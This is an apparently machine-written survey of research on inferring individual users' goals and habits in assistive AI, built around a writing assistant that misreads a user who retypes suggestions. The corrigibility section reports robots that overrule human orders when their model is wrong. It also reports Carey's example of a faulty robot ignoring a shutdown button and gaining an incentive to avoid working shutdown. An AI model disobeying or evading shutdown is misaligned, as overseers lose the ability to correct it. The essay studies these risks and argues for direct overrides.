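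In one task, simulated people chose a day's sightseeing from 100 places. About half of them had an anchoring bias and refused to consider places more than 500 metres from their current route. An assistant whose model lacked this bias could mistake a refusal to visit a distant museum for a dislike of museums. After 11 interactions, the assistant that inferred whether each person had the bias did significantly better than versions that assumed everybody or nobody had it. In another task, simulated managers controlled the stock of three products and over- or underestimated demand. Inferring each manager's error again worked better than assuming one.

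The managers earned 185.5 on average with advice and 123.7 without it. An automatic planner that knew the true goal earned 187.6. The best rival method, which watched the manager for a while and then took over, earned 165.6. The gap between 185.5 and 165.6 doesn't measure the value of modelling individuals, because the rival method also inferred each manager's bias. De Peuter and Kaski attribute much of their assistant's advantage in the sightseeing task to people's ability to ignore bad advice.

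The simulated people also behaved in ways the assistant's human model allowed for, and only the model's settings were unknown. De Peuter and Kaski did not test what happens when the model is wrong. If the model's biases include anchoring but not retyping, the assistant will still misread the user who retypes.

Poor memory can also look like an odd preference, as when someone checks the same room twice because they have forgotten what was in it. Zhu, Katt and Kaski (2025), in *More Than Irrational*, model people who act sensibly on what they remember but whose memories fade. Their simulated user enters a T-shaped maze, can look at an object in a room at the bottom, and has to walk to the arm at the top that contains the same object. At each step, the user has a fixed probability of forgetting each stored sighting of the object. When that probability is zero, the user looks once and goes straight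 to the correct arm. At 0.4 they stay to look several times, at 0.7 they turn back to check again, and at 1 they guess without looking.

The assistant considers eleven values for this probability. For each, it simulates many possible states of the user's memory, and it gives more weight to values that made the user's latest move likely. Its average error fell by 90% within 45 steps and ended below 0.01. Different memory limits can produce similar behaviour, and in one run with a true value of 0.4 the assistant was slow to rule out 0.6. Zhu and colleagues then trained an assistant to base its help on the estimate. It mostly left users with good memories alone, gave moderately forgetful users more reminders, and gave directions to users who forgot almost immediately.

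These experiments also used no real people, and they omit the hardest part of goal inference. The assistant already knew the user's goal, how the maze worked and how forgetting happened, so it had to learn only one number about the user. This is like estimating a retyper's deletion rate from cases where the designer already knows that the retyper is satisfied.

### Latent user variables

A neural network can learn how people differ without a designer listing the possible biases. He, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Representations that Enable Generalization in Assistive Tasks*, trained a robot to help simulated people with limited arm movement, for example by scratching an itch whose location the robot could not observe. One network compresses the recent interaction into four numbers, the latent user variable. Another network predicts the person's next movement from those numbers,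 so training makes them contain whatever helps the prediction, such as where the itch is. Because the person's movements provide the training signal, the robot can keep adjusting both networks with a new user, without ratings or labels.

He and colleagues left some itch positions out of training to test how the robot would do with unfamiliar people. In the simplest version of the task, it earned a normalized reward of 0.75 with familiar people and 0.48 with unfamiliar ones. A network with a memory but no latent user variable earned 0.79 and 0.25, respectively. The user variable therefore made little difference for familiar people and nearly doubled the reward for unfamiliar ones, though the robot still helped them much less than it helped familiar people. He and colleagues warn that the method has no safe fallback for people far outside the training population.

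A large shared network can also give a small personal model its starting point. In *Bootstrapping Linear Models for Fast Online Adaptation in Human-Agent Collaboration*, Newman, Paxton and colleagues (2024) simulate a person who picks up objects while a robot decides where to put them. A network trained on 1,000 simulated preferences gives every object an initial score for every place. When the person moves an object, the robot raises the score of the place the person chose and lowers the score of its own choice.

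Before any of these updates, the robot placed 77% of objects correctly when there were five objects and five places, but only 41% when there were 25 of each. Updating the scores during the task worked about as well as retraining the whole network between rounds. Each update took roughly a thousand arithmetic operations, compared with 400 million for retraining, so the robot could learn without making the person wait.

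### Reward models for individual chat users

Chat assistants often have only a handful of a user's choices between two responses to learn from. A personalized reward model tries to predict from these choices which responses the user will prefer. In *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025) ask a language model to guess why a user made each choice. They keep the guesses that best predict the user's other choices and turn them into a short written persona. A language model then judges new responses with the persona and some of the user's past choices in its prompt.

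Ryan and colleagues used comparisons by real people. Of these people, 131 were users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous chatbots, with a median of 7 comparisons each. The other 723 were participants in PRISM, an international study of what people want from AI, with a median of 22 each. The researchers kept only comparisons on which five AI judges disagreed strongly, which makes the test hard. The table gives the accuracy of the largest model they tried, which has 70 billion parameters.

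| | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge without personal information | 56.7% | 54.4% |
| AI judge with persona and past choices | 62.0% | 57.0% |
| Reward model trained on everyone's comparisons | 71.5% | 63.5% |
| The same reward model with personas added | 72.2% | 64.0% |

Personal information helped the AI judge, although the margins of error for Chatbot Arena overlap. But a reward model trained on everyone's comparisons did much better, and adding personas improved it by less than a point, well within the margin of error. One explanation is that the judge mostly learned from a user's past choices what people in these datasets like in general, which the reward model had already learned. The personas still contained some information about individuals. Ryan and colleagues had another language model compare them with what PRISM participants had said they wanted from AI, and it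 found a strong match for 56% of the correct pairs and 46–47% of random ones.

Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, measure the individual part directly, using a form of partial pooling:

reward = response features × (population weights + this user's deviation)

The training penalty on large deviations acts like the Beta prior, since a heavier penalty moves each user's model closer to the average. Setting every deviation to zero leaves a shared model, so the resulting drop in accuracy shows how much personalization contributed.

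Fitting a personal deviation from the shared weights changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a percentage point for 200 people from Community Alignment, a five-country collection of preferences, even though they had made a median of 225 comparisons each. The result was no better without the penalty, or for users with at least 250 comparisons. For new users with only five comparisons, the personal deviation lowered accuracy by 1.2 points. But the shared weights beat an off-the-shelf reward model by about three points, including for people outside the training data.

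Eldagla and colleagues tested whether the method can find individual preferences when they exist by creating artificial users with strong, conflicting tastes. In one test, personal models predicted 91% of these users' choices correctly, compared with 52% for a single shared model. The method can therefore detect large differences, but it may miss weaker ones or ones that its features don't capture.

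Eldagla and colleagues also found an error in the released code for LoRe, an earlier personalization method. The code formatted rejected responses as lists, with brackets and quotation marks, and preferred responses as ordinary text, so a model could identify the preferred response from the punctuation. When they corrected the error, accuracy fell from about 98% to about 59%.

Other recent results are also discouraging. *Test-Time Personalization* (2026) used reward models to choose among several candidate responses. For product reviews, a reward model trained on a single user's data chose worse than one trained on everyone's data. On another task, the model trained on everyone's data did no better than choosing at random. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) found that larger reward models were not reliably better at predicting individual preferences.

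### Users far from the training population

An average gain near zero could hide a large benefit for a few unusual users. *PAFO* reports results for such users separately, in two populations constructed so that some preferences are rare. In Personal-LLM, the minority is the 15% of users whose preferences have the least support among other users. In DSP, each of three minority preferences is held by 5% of users.

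| Reward model | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority | DSP, minority | DSP, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 56.7% | 87.9% | 31.5% | 78.8% |
| VPL | 50.3% | 86.7% | 30.9% | 77.2% |
| GPO | 34.0% | 88.8% | 33.7% | 78.2% |
| P-RLHF | 70.3% | 89.3% | 69.7% | 78.4% |
| Group specialists merged into one model | 75.0% | 91.1% | 74.5% | 78.7% |

The shared model scores far below the 50% expected from chance for the DSP minority, presumably because it predicts the majority's choice for people who often want the opposite. VPL infers a latent variable from a user's comparisons, and GPO trains a network to predict preferences from a few examples. Although both methods are personalized, they do worse than the shared model for the minority on Personal-LLM. *PAFO* suggests that such methods can inherit the shared model's bias towards common preferences.

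P-RLHF, which gives the language model a learned set of numbers for each user as an extra input, does much better. Personalization can therefore help unusual users a great deal, but only with some designs. The last row shows the method *PAFO* proposes. A single model learns to reproduce the judgements of the separate group models, so it needs no group labels after training.

Some researchers train models to adapt quickly to new people. *One Adapts to Any* (2026) found that this approach works much less well for users with unique or inconsistent feedback, so it gives more weight in training to the users its model predicts worst. This weighting does not separate unusual users from careless ones, because both are hard to predict.

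*Prompt-Space Meta-Learning Does Not Transfer Across Users* (2026) treats each user as a separate task and tries to learn a general procedure for adapting prompts to new users. The procedure did not transfer to new users, and the paper compares this result to a known problem in which a model learns shortcuts that work for the training users instead of learning to adapt. *Steerable Pluralistic Policy Alignment from Anonymized Crowd Feedback* (2026) had more success in two simulated control tasks, where its models adapted better than VPL when given 30 questions to ask a new user whose behaviour was absent from training.

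### How people change once an assistant is helping

All these methods treat habits as facts about the user, but people also adapt to the assistant. The problem is familiar in shared control, where a person steers a robot while software adjusts the steering. Designers of these systems usually assume stationarity, meaning that people give the same commands with the software's help as without it. This makes it simpler to infer the person's goal, because designers don't have to model how the person and the software adapt to each other.

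Aronson and Short (2024), in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance*, tested the assumption in two experiments, using software that blended two commands:

motion = γ × user's command + (1 − γ) × assistant's command

In the first experiment, 24 people used arrow keys to steer a fast-moving ball into bubbles on a screen. Each person played with γ set to 1, 0.5 and 0, in an order that varied between participants. At 1 the software gave no help, and at 0 the keys only influenced its guess about the target. Three people described steering in a general direction when γ was 1, and ten did when it was 0.5. Ten described pressing keys more or less at random when γ was 0, compared with one when it was 1. The recorded key presses were consistent with these accounts, since people changed direction less often when the software did more.

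A profile fitted to someone's key presses at γ = 0 would describe a careless user with no clear target, even though the same person steered much more carefully when the result depended on their steering.

In the second experiment, 30 people guided a robot arm towards a cup while the software pulled it towards places with no cup. They succeeded in 35% of their first four attempts, and everyone succeeded at least once in eight attempts. Aronson and Short conclude that people learned to compensate for the software, and success did rise slightly with practice. But someone who simply keeps pushing towards the cup will also overcome some of the pull. Participants also had no practice beforehand, so some of the improvement may have come from getting used to the robot. The bubble game is better evidence because it compares the same people with and without help, though both tasks were simple and most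 participants were students.

Some participants also moved the robot arm around just to see how it responded. An assistant that interprets every movement as a step towards a goal would misread them.

Users of a writing assistant could easily change in similar ways. Once they discover that deleting a suggestion brings up another one, even satisfied users may delete more often to see alternatives. The deletion rates in their profiles will then be too low, and the assistant will wrongly treat the extra deletions as signs of dissatisfaction. Redesigning the assistant could make every user's profile out of date at once.

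### Drifting habits and stale profiles

Habits also change for reasons unrelated to the assistant. The simple version of partial pooling gives old deletions as much weight as new ones, so its estimate adjusts slowly when a habit changes. Suppose that after the 100 known cases the retyper stops retyping and deletes only 10% of the suggestions they like. Twenty cases later, the estimated rate has fallen only from 0.645 to 0.56. A longer record would make the correction even slower.

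One remedy is to give older data less weight. If each new case multiplies the weight of all earlier ones by 0.95, the user's whole record never has more weight than 20 new cases would. With this weighting, the estimate has fallen to about 0.24 twenty cases after the retyper changes habit.

However, fading keeps the estimate too low for a retyper who doesn't change. Their record can never count for more than twice as much as the prior's ten imaginary suggestions, so the estimate settles at 0.50 rather than 0.7. The designer could give the prior less weight, but estimates for ordinary users would then be noisier.

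Newman and colleagues tested the effect of a sudden change by giving their simulated people a different random preference after ten rounds. Every model's accuracy dropped. The model that combined a shared starting point with quick personal updates lost the least accuracy at first, but in the largest task it recovered more slowly than the large network, which had more data to retrain on.

In that experiment, the person showed the robot the right place after each mistake. Most assistants don't get this kind of correction. When a writing assistant records a sudden rise in deletions, the user may have formed a new habit or changed their taste, or the suggestions may have become worse, and no one tells the assistant which.

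## The case for asking the user and leaving decisions open to correction

When a user's deletions suddenly rise, the user often knows why and could tell the assistant. A fourth approach builds on this. Its supporters expect every model of human behaviour, shared or personal, to be wrong about somebody, so they want an assistant to detect when its model fits badly, ask instead of guessing, offer options instead of acting alone, and change course when the user objects. This takes less data on each user than building a separate model for each one. But the assistant still needs some model of human behaviour to decide when to ask and to interpret the answer, so a bad model can still do harm.

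### Confidence in the human model

Confidence-aware inference estimates how well a human model predicts a particular person. It comes from work on robots that move among people. Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, took β, which usually stands for a person's rationality, and reinterpreted it as the robot's confidence in its model. If someone walks straight towards a goal the robot knows about, a high β explains their steps best. If they swerve around a coffee spill that the robot hasn't detected, a low β explains them better. The robot updates its belief about β after every step:

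new belief(β) ∝ P(step | position, goal, β) × old belief(β)

About ten possible values of β are enough. The robot gradually discounts older steps, so its confidence can recover. When β is low, the model gives similar probabilities to every direction, so the robot plans for a wider range of places the person might be.

Fisac and colleagues recorded 48 walks by 16 people and simulated a small drone flying around them. When people avoided the spill, a drone that kept updating β almost always stayed at a safe distance and arrived sooner than drones with β fixed at a high or low value. When people walked to a place missing from the drone's list of goals, all three versions kept similar distances, but the updating drone was several seconds faster. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) applies the same principle to cars, and *Fast Confidence-Aware Human Prediction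 via Hardware-accelerated Bayesian Inference for Safe Robot Navigation* (2026) speeds up the calculation.

Avoiding a pedestrian requires only a prediction, but an assistant has to infer a goal. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues therefore estimate the goal and β together in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). Twelve people guided a robot arm carrying a cup of coffee. The robot's list of possible concerns included keeping the cup away from a laptop, and when people steered around the laptop, ten of the twelve demonstrations gave high confidence in the right goal. The list did not include keeping the cup away from the person's body. When people did that, β was low and no goal was clearly more likely than the others.

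In a further study, twelve people corrected the arm by pushing it while it moved. When the correction concerned something missing from the list, the confidence-aware robot ended up significantly closer to the movement people wanted than a robot with a fixed β did. The two robots did equally well when the list included it.

### A user whose actions look like noise

One task in the first study involved a habit instead of a missing goal. Bobu and colleagues asked people to keep the cup close to the table. The best way to do this, by the robot's formula, was to lower the cup straight to the table and keep it there, but most people lowered it gradually. This habit made a single demonstration look noisy and left the robot unsure of the goal, but did not mislead it. All twelve demonstrations together pointed to the right goal.

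Deletion habits can have the same harmless effect, but only if they resemble noise. Suppose a writing assistant starts with two equally likely possibilities. Either the population-level model describes this user, or β is zero and each deletion is a coin flip. The table shows what the assistant would infer about two users who are satisfied throughout.

| Satisfied user | P(dissatisfied), fixed model, 10 suggestions | P(dissatisfied), confidence-aware, 10 suggestions | P(dissatisfied), confidence-aware, 100 suggestions |
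|---|---|---|---|
| Deletes 50% | 0.947 | 0.524 | 0.500 |
| Deletes 70% (the retyper) | 0.99996 | 0.731 | 0.996 |

The method works for the first user, whose deletions look like coin flips. For the retyper, it helps at first and then fails, because the retyper's rate of 0.7 is closer to the dissatisfied rate of 0.8 than to the coin-flip rate of 0.5. The model therefore interprets the retyper's actions as signs of a different goal rather than as noise.

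Bobu and colleagues met the same problem with the robot arm. From one starting position, some people who were keeping the cup away from their bodies also happened to avoid the laptop, and the robot inferred with high confidence that they cared about the laptop. Bobu and colleagues expect such mistakes to be more common when the list of possible goals is longer, because some goal on it will fit almost any behaviour. Even low confidence doesn't show whether the list lacks the right goal or the person is pursuing a listed goal in an unexpected way, so the assistant has reason to ask a question but little indication of which one.

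### Deference under a wrong human model

An assistant that is unsure of the goal has good reason to accept correction, because the correction carries information about the goal. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) examine the limits of this argument in *Should Robots be Obedient?*. In their setup, a person orders a robot to take an action, and the robot either obeys or does what it estimates is best for the person. They prove that a robot with a correct model never does worse on average by acting on its estimate than by obeying every order. It does strictly better unless the person never makes a mistake, because a robot that always obeys also carries out the person's errors.

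The result depends on the model being correct. When Milli and colleagues simulated a robot whose model lacked some of the features a person cared about, the robot obeyed less than it should have and could do worse than one that followed every order. This is probably because an order given for the sake of a missing feature looks like a mistake, and a robot that allows for human error will overrule it. Adding irrelevant features made the robot more obedient, and it still did better than one that followed every order. Milli and colleagues recommend erring towards a more complex model.

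A wrong estimate of how often people make mistakes did less harm, at least for a robot that acts on whichever goal makes the orders most likely. Changing the assumed rationality rescales all the estimated rewards without changing which action is best, but this does not protect against errors caused by habits.

The retyper example shows how a wrong model can leave a user's correction with little effect. Suppose the user is asked and says, "I'm happy with these suggestions." If satisfied users say this with probability 0.9 and dissatisfied users say it out of politeness with probability 0.1, the statement divides the odds of dissatisfaction by nine. After seven deletions in ten suggestions, those odds are about 23,000 to 1 under the population-level model. The statement reduces them to about 2,600 to 1, so the assistant is still 99.96% sure that the user is dissatisfied. For the confidence-aware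 assistant, the probability of dissatisfaction falls from 0.731 to 0.232, so it concludes that the user is probably satisfied.

Milli and colleagues propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys the first few orders (ten in their simulations) and checks, for each one, whether its estimate from that order alone would have led it to obey. A robot of the kind they recommend should nearly always find that it would, because almost any sensible order is the best action for some goal. If it often finds that it wouldn't, its list of goals is probably incomplete, and it should keep obeying. In simulations, this improved the results of robots with missing features and didn't harm the others. The test would not catch the retyper, though, because deletion is a sensible action for a dissatisfied user.

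In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) objects that the test relies on parts of the robot's software that may be faulty. If the robot can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both under the same name, it will predict the person's orders perfectly, pass the test, and then always carry out the bad action.

Carey's main example concerns shutdown. A person's goal parameter is 0 or 1, with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 if the parameter is 0 and −50 if it is 1, while a safe action is always worth 1. There is a 10% chance that the designers have made a sign error, so that the robot calculates the risky action as worth 2 or 54. A robot with this error takes the risky action whatever the person orders, even if it has inferred the goal parameter correctly, because the error is in how it calculates the action's value from that parameter. The resulting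 5% chance of losing 50 makes the robot worse than useless on average. Adding a shutdown button doesn't help if the robot decides whether to respond to it, because the robot calculates that shutting down would be a mistake.

If shutdown is automatic, the person can order the safe action, stop a robot that disobeys, and expect a payoff of 0.9. But a faulty robot may then have an incentive to avoid situations in which the shutdown button works. Carey argues for a small, separately verified module that can override the rest of the system, and for a design that gives the system no incentive to disable that module. For a writing assistant, the equivalent is a switch that turns suggestions off directly, without first estimating whether the user means it.

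The two papers agree more than their titles suggest. Relying on an assistant's uncertainty to make it defer to people works when the goals it considers possible include the right one, its model of people is roughly correct, and it has not yet become certain. A direct override is valuable because it still works when those conditions fail.

### One-round pragmatic assistance

A person can also correct an assistant through their choice of action, if the assistant treats actions as messages. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose this remedy because people could not correct their block-building robot in time when it interpreted their actions literally, as if they were acting alone. Their "pragmatic" robot assumes that the person has predicted how a literal robot would react and has chosen a block accordingly.

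Of the two shapes in the example, only the second needs a block on top, so even a literal robot will respond correctly to a top block. A side block fits both shapes and would leave the robot in some doubt, so someone who wants the second shape should start with the top block. A side block therefore implies that the person wants the first shape. If the robot assumes the person is fully rational, seeing a side block raises its belief in the first shape to 1 from any starting probability above zero, while the literal robot's belief could rise only from 0.25 to 0.4.

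Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible teamwork under two conditions. No two goals can share a best opening action, and using these actions as signals must have no downside for the person. When both conditions hold, the calculation is about as fast as planning with a known goal. Their evidence is a proof and calculations for the two shapes, with no human participants.

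They argue that a pragmatic robot gives people more control even if it models them inaccurately, because it responds more strongly to what they do. That is true of people who know the convention and use it to signal, but the stronger response harms people who aren't signalling. For example, someone who wants the second shape might always start at the side out of habit. The literal robot, with its belief in the first shape at 0.4, builds the right shape. The pragmatic robot treats the habit as a signal, becomes certain of the first shape and builds the wrong one.

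### When a question is worth asking

A spoken or written question avoids some of this guesswork, at the price of the user's time. Researchers usually decide whether to ask by calculating the value of information, meaning the expected improvement in the assistant's next decision once it has the answer. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, build this into an assistance game. Their method, REVOIR, has a language model propose several things the user might want and simulate the answer each kind of user would give. It then compares acting at once with

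value of asking = expected value of acting after the answer − cost of the question − cost of the answer

Suppose the writing assistant must either keep its style or change it, the right choice is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, and the user's answers are correct 90% of the time. The confidence-aware assistant gives a probability of 0.731 that changing style is right, so its expected value is 0.731 if it changes style now and 0.9 if it asks first. It should ask if the question's burden on the user is less than the difference, 0.169. The assistant with the population-level model gives a probability of 0.99996 and would change style whatever the user answered, so it calculates that asking is worth nothing, even though it is wrong about this user. After 100 suggestions, the confidence-aware assistant has also stopped asking.

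Asking the user can't replace a good estimate of how reliable the model of human behaviour is. Without that estimate, an assistant could ask occasionally at random, or whenever its inference would lead to a large change, but it would also interrupt many users it understands.

The calculation works well when an assistant is suitably uncertain. On a simulated household benchmark, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' hidden preferences, compared with 44% for a model trained specifically to ask questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also beat an assistant that always asked by about six points, but only when it had examples of other users' preferences to draw on. Without those examples, it roughly matched the assistant that always asked, with far fewer questions, so some knowledge of people in general made the answers more useful.

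In a second task, which involved answering ambiguous questions, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let users correct wrong answers. REVOIR then asked for clarification less often, since trying an answer and being corrected can take less effort than asking first. The users in both tasks were simulated, but human judges agreed with the simulator on whether to accept an answer in 72 of 89 cases.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) weighs the benefit of a question against the user's mental effort in tasks such as medical diagnosis and booking flights. Its rule matched or beat the best hand-tuned thresholds for asking. Both this rule and REVOIR need an estimate of how much a question burdens the user, and users differ in how much they mind interruptions. REVOIR also looks only one question ahead. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) points out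 that a question may have little value in itself but make a useful follow-up possible. "Do you usually retype what you delete?" is such a question, because the answer affects how the assistant should interpret what the user does next.

### How often language models ask, and what users gain

By default, language models have tended to ask users too few questions. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) found that models often recognized an ambiguous question when asked to judge it, but overwhelmingly answered it directly in ordinary use. Giving them retrieved documents made them even less likely to ask. *AgentAbstain* (2026) describes similar results from other benchmarks, including one on which ten models asked too rarely, a problem that worsened as conversations grew longer. More reasoning doesn't seem to fix this, since Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that reasoning models generally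 asked fewer questions at higher effort settings.

Asking more often is not enough. *LHAW* (2026) tested models on long tasks with missing information. The model that asked the most questions had the largest overall improvement but gained little from each one, while some models that asked selectively gained much more per question. A question also doesn't help if the user can't answer it. *Asking What Matters* (2026) trained a model to choose questions that were relevant to a software task and that users could probably answer. The trained model matched GPT-5's success rate while asking an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1.

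Those studies measure whether the assistant does better, while Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, measured how questions affect the user. They had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock. Half first answered two questions about their preferences. Everyone received three replies, two of which broke a requirement stated in the task.

| | No questions | Two questions first |
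|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a reply | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct replies accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty replies accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Replies followed by a request based on preference | 19% | 11% |
| Satisfaction with the assistant, out of 7 | 4.9 | 5.3 |

People who answered questions felt better understood and had less reason to ask for changes, but they also checked the replies less. This effect was strongest on the topics they had been asked about. They accepted 60% of replies with a fault in one of those topics, compared with 43% of replies with a fault elsewhere. A faulty plan might, for example, respect someone's choice to install the lock themselves but deliver it a week after the deadline. Zheng and colleagues can't tell whether the questions or the more personal replies made people less vigilant. The decisions were hypothetical, so people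 may check more carefully when their own money is at stake.

Asking made people less likely to correct the assistant, which complicates the view that assistants should both ask and rely on correction. An assistant can also conclude little from a lack of objections, because people were only about one and a half times as likely to accept a correct reply unchanged as a faulty one, whether or not the assistant asked questions.

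Users' answers also need interpreting, because response styles affect them as they affect ratings. Zheng and colleagues' questions offered two options, each with a benefit and a drawback, which leaves less room for simply agreeing. But people sometimes don't know what they want until they see it, and someone who habitually retypes may never have noticed that they do it.

### Why optional suggestions can still do harm

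*Suggestion-Based Assistance of Suboptimal Users in Sequential Decision-Making Tasks* (Dieckow and Murena, 2026) shows that offering a suggestion and letting the user decide can leave the user worse off than no help at all, even though the user can always refuse. In the paper's example, a user first chooses left or right. Left ends the task with a reward of 0.5. Right leads to a second choice, where left gives a reward of −1 and right gives 1. An inexperienced user goes left at the start and gets 0.5, but would pick at random if they reached the second choice.

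The best plan is to go right twice, so an assistant that considers only the task suggests right both times. Suppose the user accepts each suggestion with probability α and otherwise does what they would have done alone. Their average reward is

(1 − α)/2 + α²

The first term comes from users who refuse the first suggestion and take the safe 0.5. Those who accept it reach the second choice, where accepting again earns 1 and picking at random earns nothing on average. If α is 0.25, users earn 0.44 on average, less than they would have earned alone. The suggestions help only if α is above 0.5.

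Each suggestion is correct for someone who follows the whole plan, but this user may follow only the first half and end up in a situation they can't handle. Something similar happens to a writer who accepts an assistant's proposal to move the conclusion to the front, then rejects the edits needed to make the rest fit.

The remedy is to plan for the user's likely refusals. In the example, an assistant that knows α is below one half should suggest left. Dieckow and Murena prove that if the assistant knows how often the user accepts suggestions and what they do when they don't accept, the best suggestions for that user never leave them worse off than no help. When the assistant doesn't know these things, it can estimate them from the user's responses, which again means making estimates for each user.

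When users in a simulated navigation task accepted no more than 30% of suggestions, an assistant that did this clearly outperformed one that suggested the best route for the task. Performance suffered most when the assistant overestimated how often a user would accept. When users grew less willing to accept suggestions over time and the assistant could stay silent, it made suggestions only when they mattered most. Dieckow and Murena have not yet tested the method with people.

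## Can a different habit be told apart from a different goal?

A lawyer who dislikes an assistant's suggestions and a user who likes them but retypes them can leave nearly the same log of deletions. All four approaches need a way to tell these users apart. The general problem can't be solved from behaviour alone, however much of it an assistant observes. In practice, researchers in several fields get around this by observing people in situations where their goals are already known.

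### One behaviour, many explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, divide a person into two parts. A reward function R records what the person wants, and a planner p turns those wants into actions. The planner is a human model without the randomness, and it contains all of the person's skills, habits and biases. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour π, so any pair that satisfies

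p(R) = π

is a possible explanation. Every reward function belongs to some such pair, because for any R there is a planner that ignores R and produces π regardless. The argument assumes an observer who already knows what the person would do in every situation, so further observation cannot help.

Their example is a hand of poker. Alice has a very strong hand, but Bob has been betting confidently. She calls his bet instead of folding, and there are at least two explanations:

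- Alice wants to win the money, and the odds tell her that Bob's hand is weaker.
- Alice wants Bob to win, because she hopes to seduce him, and his confidence tells her that his hand is stronger.

The two goals are exact opposites, yet both predict Alice's call. Someone who saw her play when she knew Bob's cards could probably tell which goal she had. Armstrong and Mindermann answer that this observer would already be relying on many assumptions about how people behave.

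When several explanations fit the data equally well, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and find that some of the simplest explanations are absurd. In one, the person wants nothing and acts by rote. In another, the person wants to perform exactly the actions they perform. The programs for these contain little more than a description of the behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter, because every explanation has to generate the behaviour. A sensible explanation needs extra detail, such as why irrelevant numbers sway people's offers for chocolate more than their offers for wine. They give qualitative reasons for this last claim but don't prove it.

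There is a proof that simplicity cannot settle whether a person wants something or its opposite. If a model describes someone who pursues a goal competently, reversing both the goal and the planner describes someone who wants the opposite and is consistently bad at getting it. Both descriptions produce the same behaviour, and written as programs they have about the same length in any reasonable programming language.

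Some ambiguity remains even when the observer knows how the person decides. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) restates a result from economics, that behaviour then determines the reward except for a term that depends only on the situation. This is milder, because all the remaining rewards lead to the same behaviour in the setting where the observer watched it. The trouble comes when the setting changes. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that the reward

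r(s, a) = log π(a | s)

fits any recorded behaviour perfectly. Applied to the retyper, it implies that deleting sentences is a pleasure in itself, and an assistant that believed this would supply more sentences to delete. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of research on how people choose routes and activities, adds that a learned reward can absorb beliefs and constraints missing from the model. For example, a commuter who hasn't heard of a new train line will look like someone who dislikes trains.

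People can still infer each other's goals, and they routinely do so and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share "normative assumptions", meaning beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly sensible behaviour. They argue that people could not have learned these assumptions from observation alone. One such assumption is that users want the text they leave in a finished document. This would be enough to recognize a retyper who restores a deleted sentence word for word, but a designer has to supply the assumption because it can't be learned from keystrokes alone.

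### Learning biases from data

*On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) examines how few assumptions are enough to tell a person's habits from their goals. It describes a student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts a month early, and still misses the deadline because they underestimated the work. An assistant that blames a weakness for immediate rewards might infer that the student enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that the student can enjoy writing it again.

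Shah and colleagues let a neural network learn the planner instead of choosing a bias in advance. They assume that a person plans the same way across similar tasks, so data from many tasks can reveal the planner. The reversed goal would still explain the behaviour perfectly, so they add one of two further assumptions. Either the person is close to optimal, in which case the network starts by imitating an optimal planner, or the designer knows the person's goal in some of the tasks. Those tasks are *anchors*, cases where the true goal or state is known, so the behaviour reveals how the person expresses it.

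They tested both versions on simulated people walking around small grids with rewards and penalties. Some planned well, and others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation. The version with anchors learned the planner from 7,000 examples with known goals, then inferred the goals in 1,000 more. The table shows the reward an assistant would earn by acting on the inferred goal, as a share of the maximum. It averages the results over six kinds of people who always took what they thought was the best action, and over the same six with random noise added.

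| How the assistant models the person | Without noise | With noise |
|---|---|---|
| Network that assumes optimal behaviour | 87% | 47% |
| Network that assumes Boltzmann rationality | 75% | 85% |
| Network that learns from known goals | 87% | 92% |
| Network that learns from a near-optimal start | 87% | 86% |
| Exact planning formula, no learned biases | 96% | 48% |

Learning the planner was safer than assuming one, since both learning versions did well in both columns. When Shah and colleagues removed the near-optimal start and supplied no known goals, the score fell to about 3%, as the theory would suggest. The network was also an imperfect planner. For a person with no bias and no noise, the exact formula scored 98% and the learned planners about 87%, so the assistant's added flexibility could make it less precise.

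Known goals gave no advantage in the first column, probably because the other learning version assumes people are close to optimal, and most of the simulated people were. That assumption is riskier for a retyper, who regularly deletes text they want. All the demonstrations in each experiment came from people with the same bias, so the study didn't test whether anchors can separate one person's habits from another's.

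A more recent method, *Supervised Reward Inference* (Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues, 2025), drops the planner and trains a network to infer rewards directly from behaviour, using examples where the rewards are known. It comes close to the maximum score on the benchmark of Shah and colleagues, and it can learn from behaviour that isn't an attempt at the task, such as a gesture. Its guarantee holds only if users behave like the people in the training examples, so it does not cover a retyper if the examples contained none.

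### Mistaken beliefs about the controls

Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, used anchors with real people. They started from the idea that a clumsy action may be sensible given a mistaken belief about what the controls do. Their human model is Boltzmann-rational, with the value of an action given by

Q(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γV(s′)], where s′ follows T(s′ | s, a)

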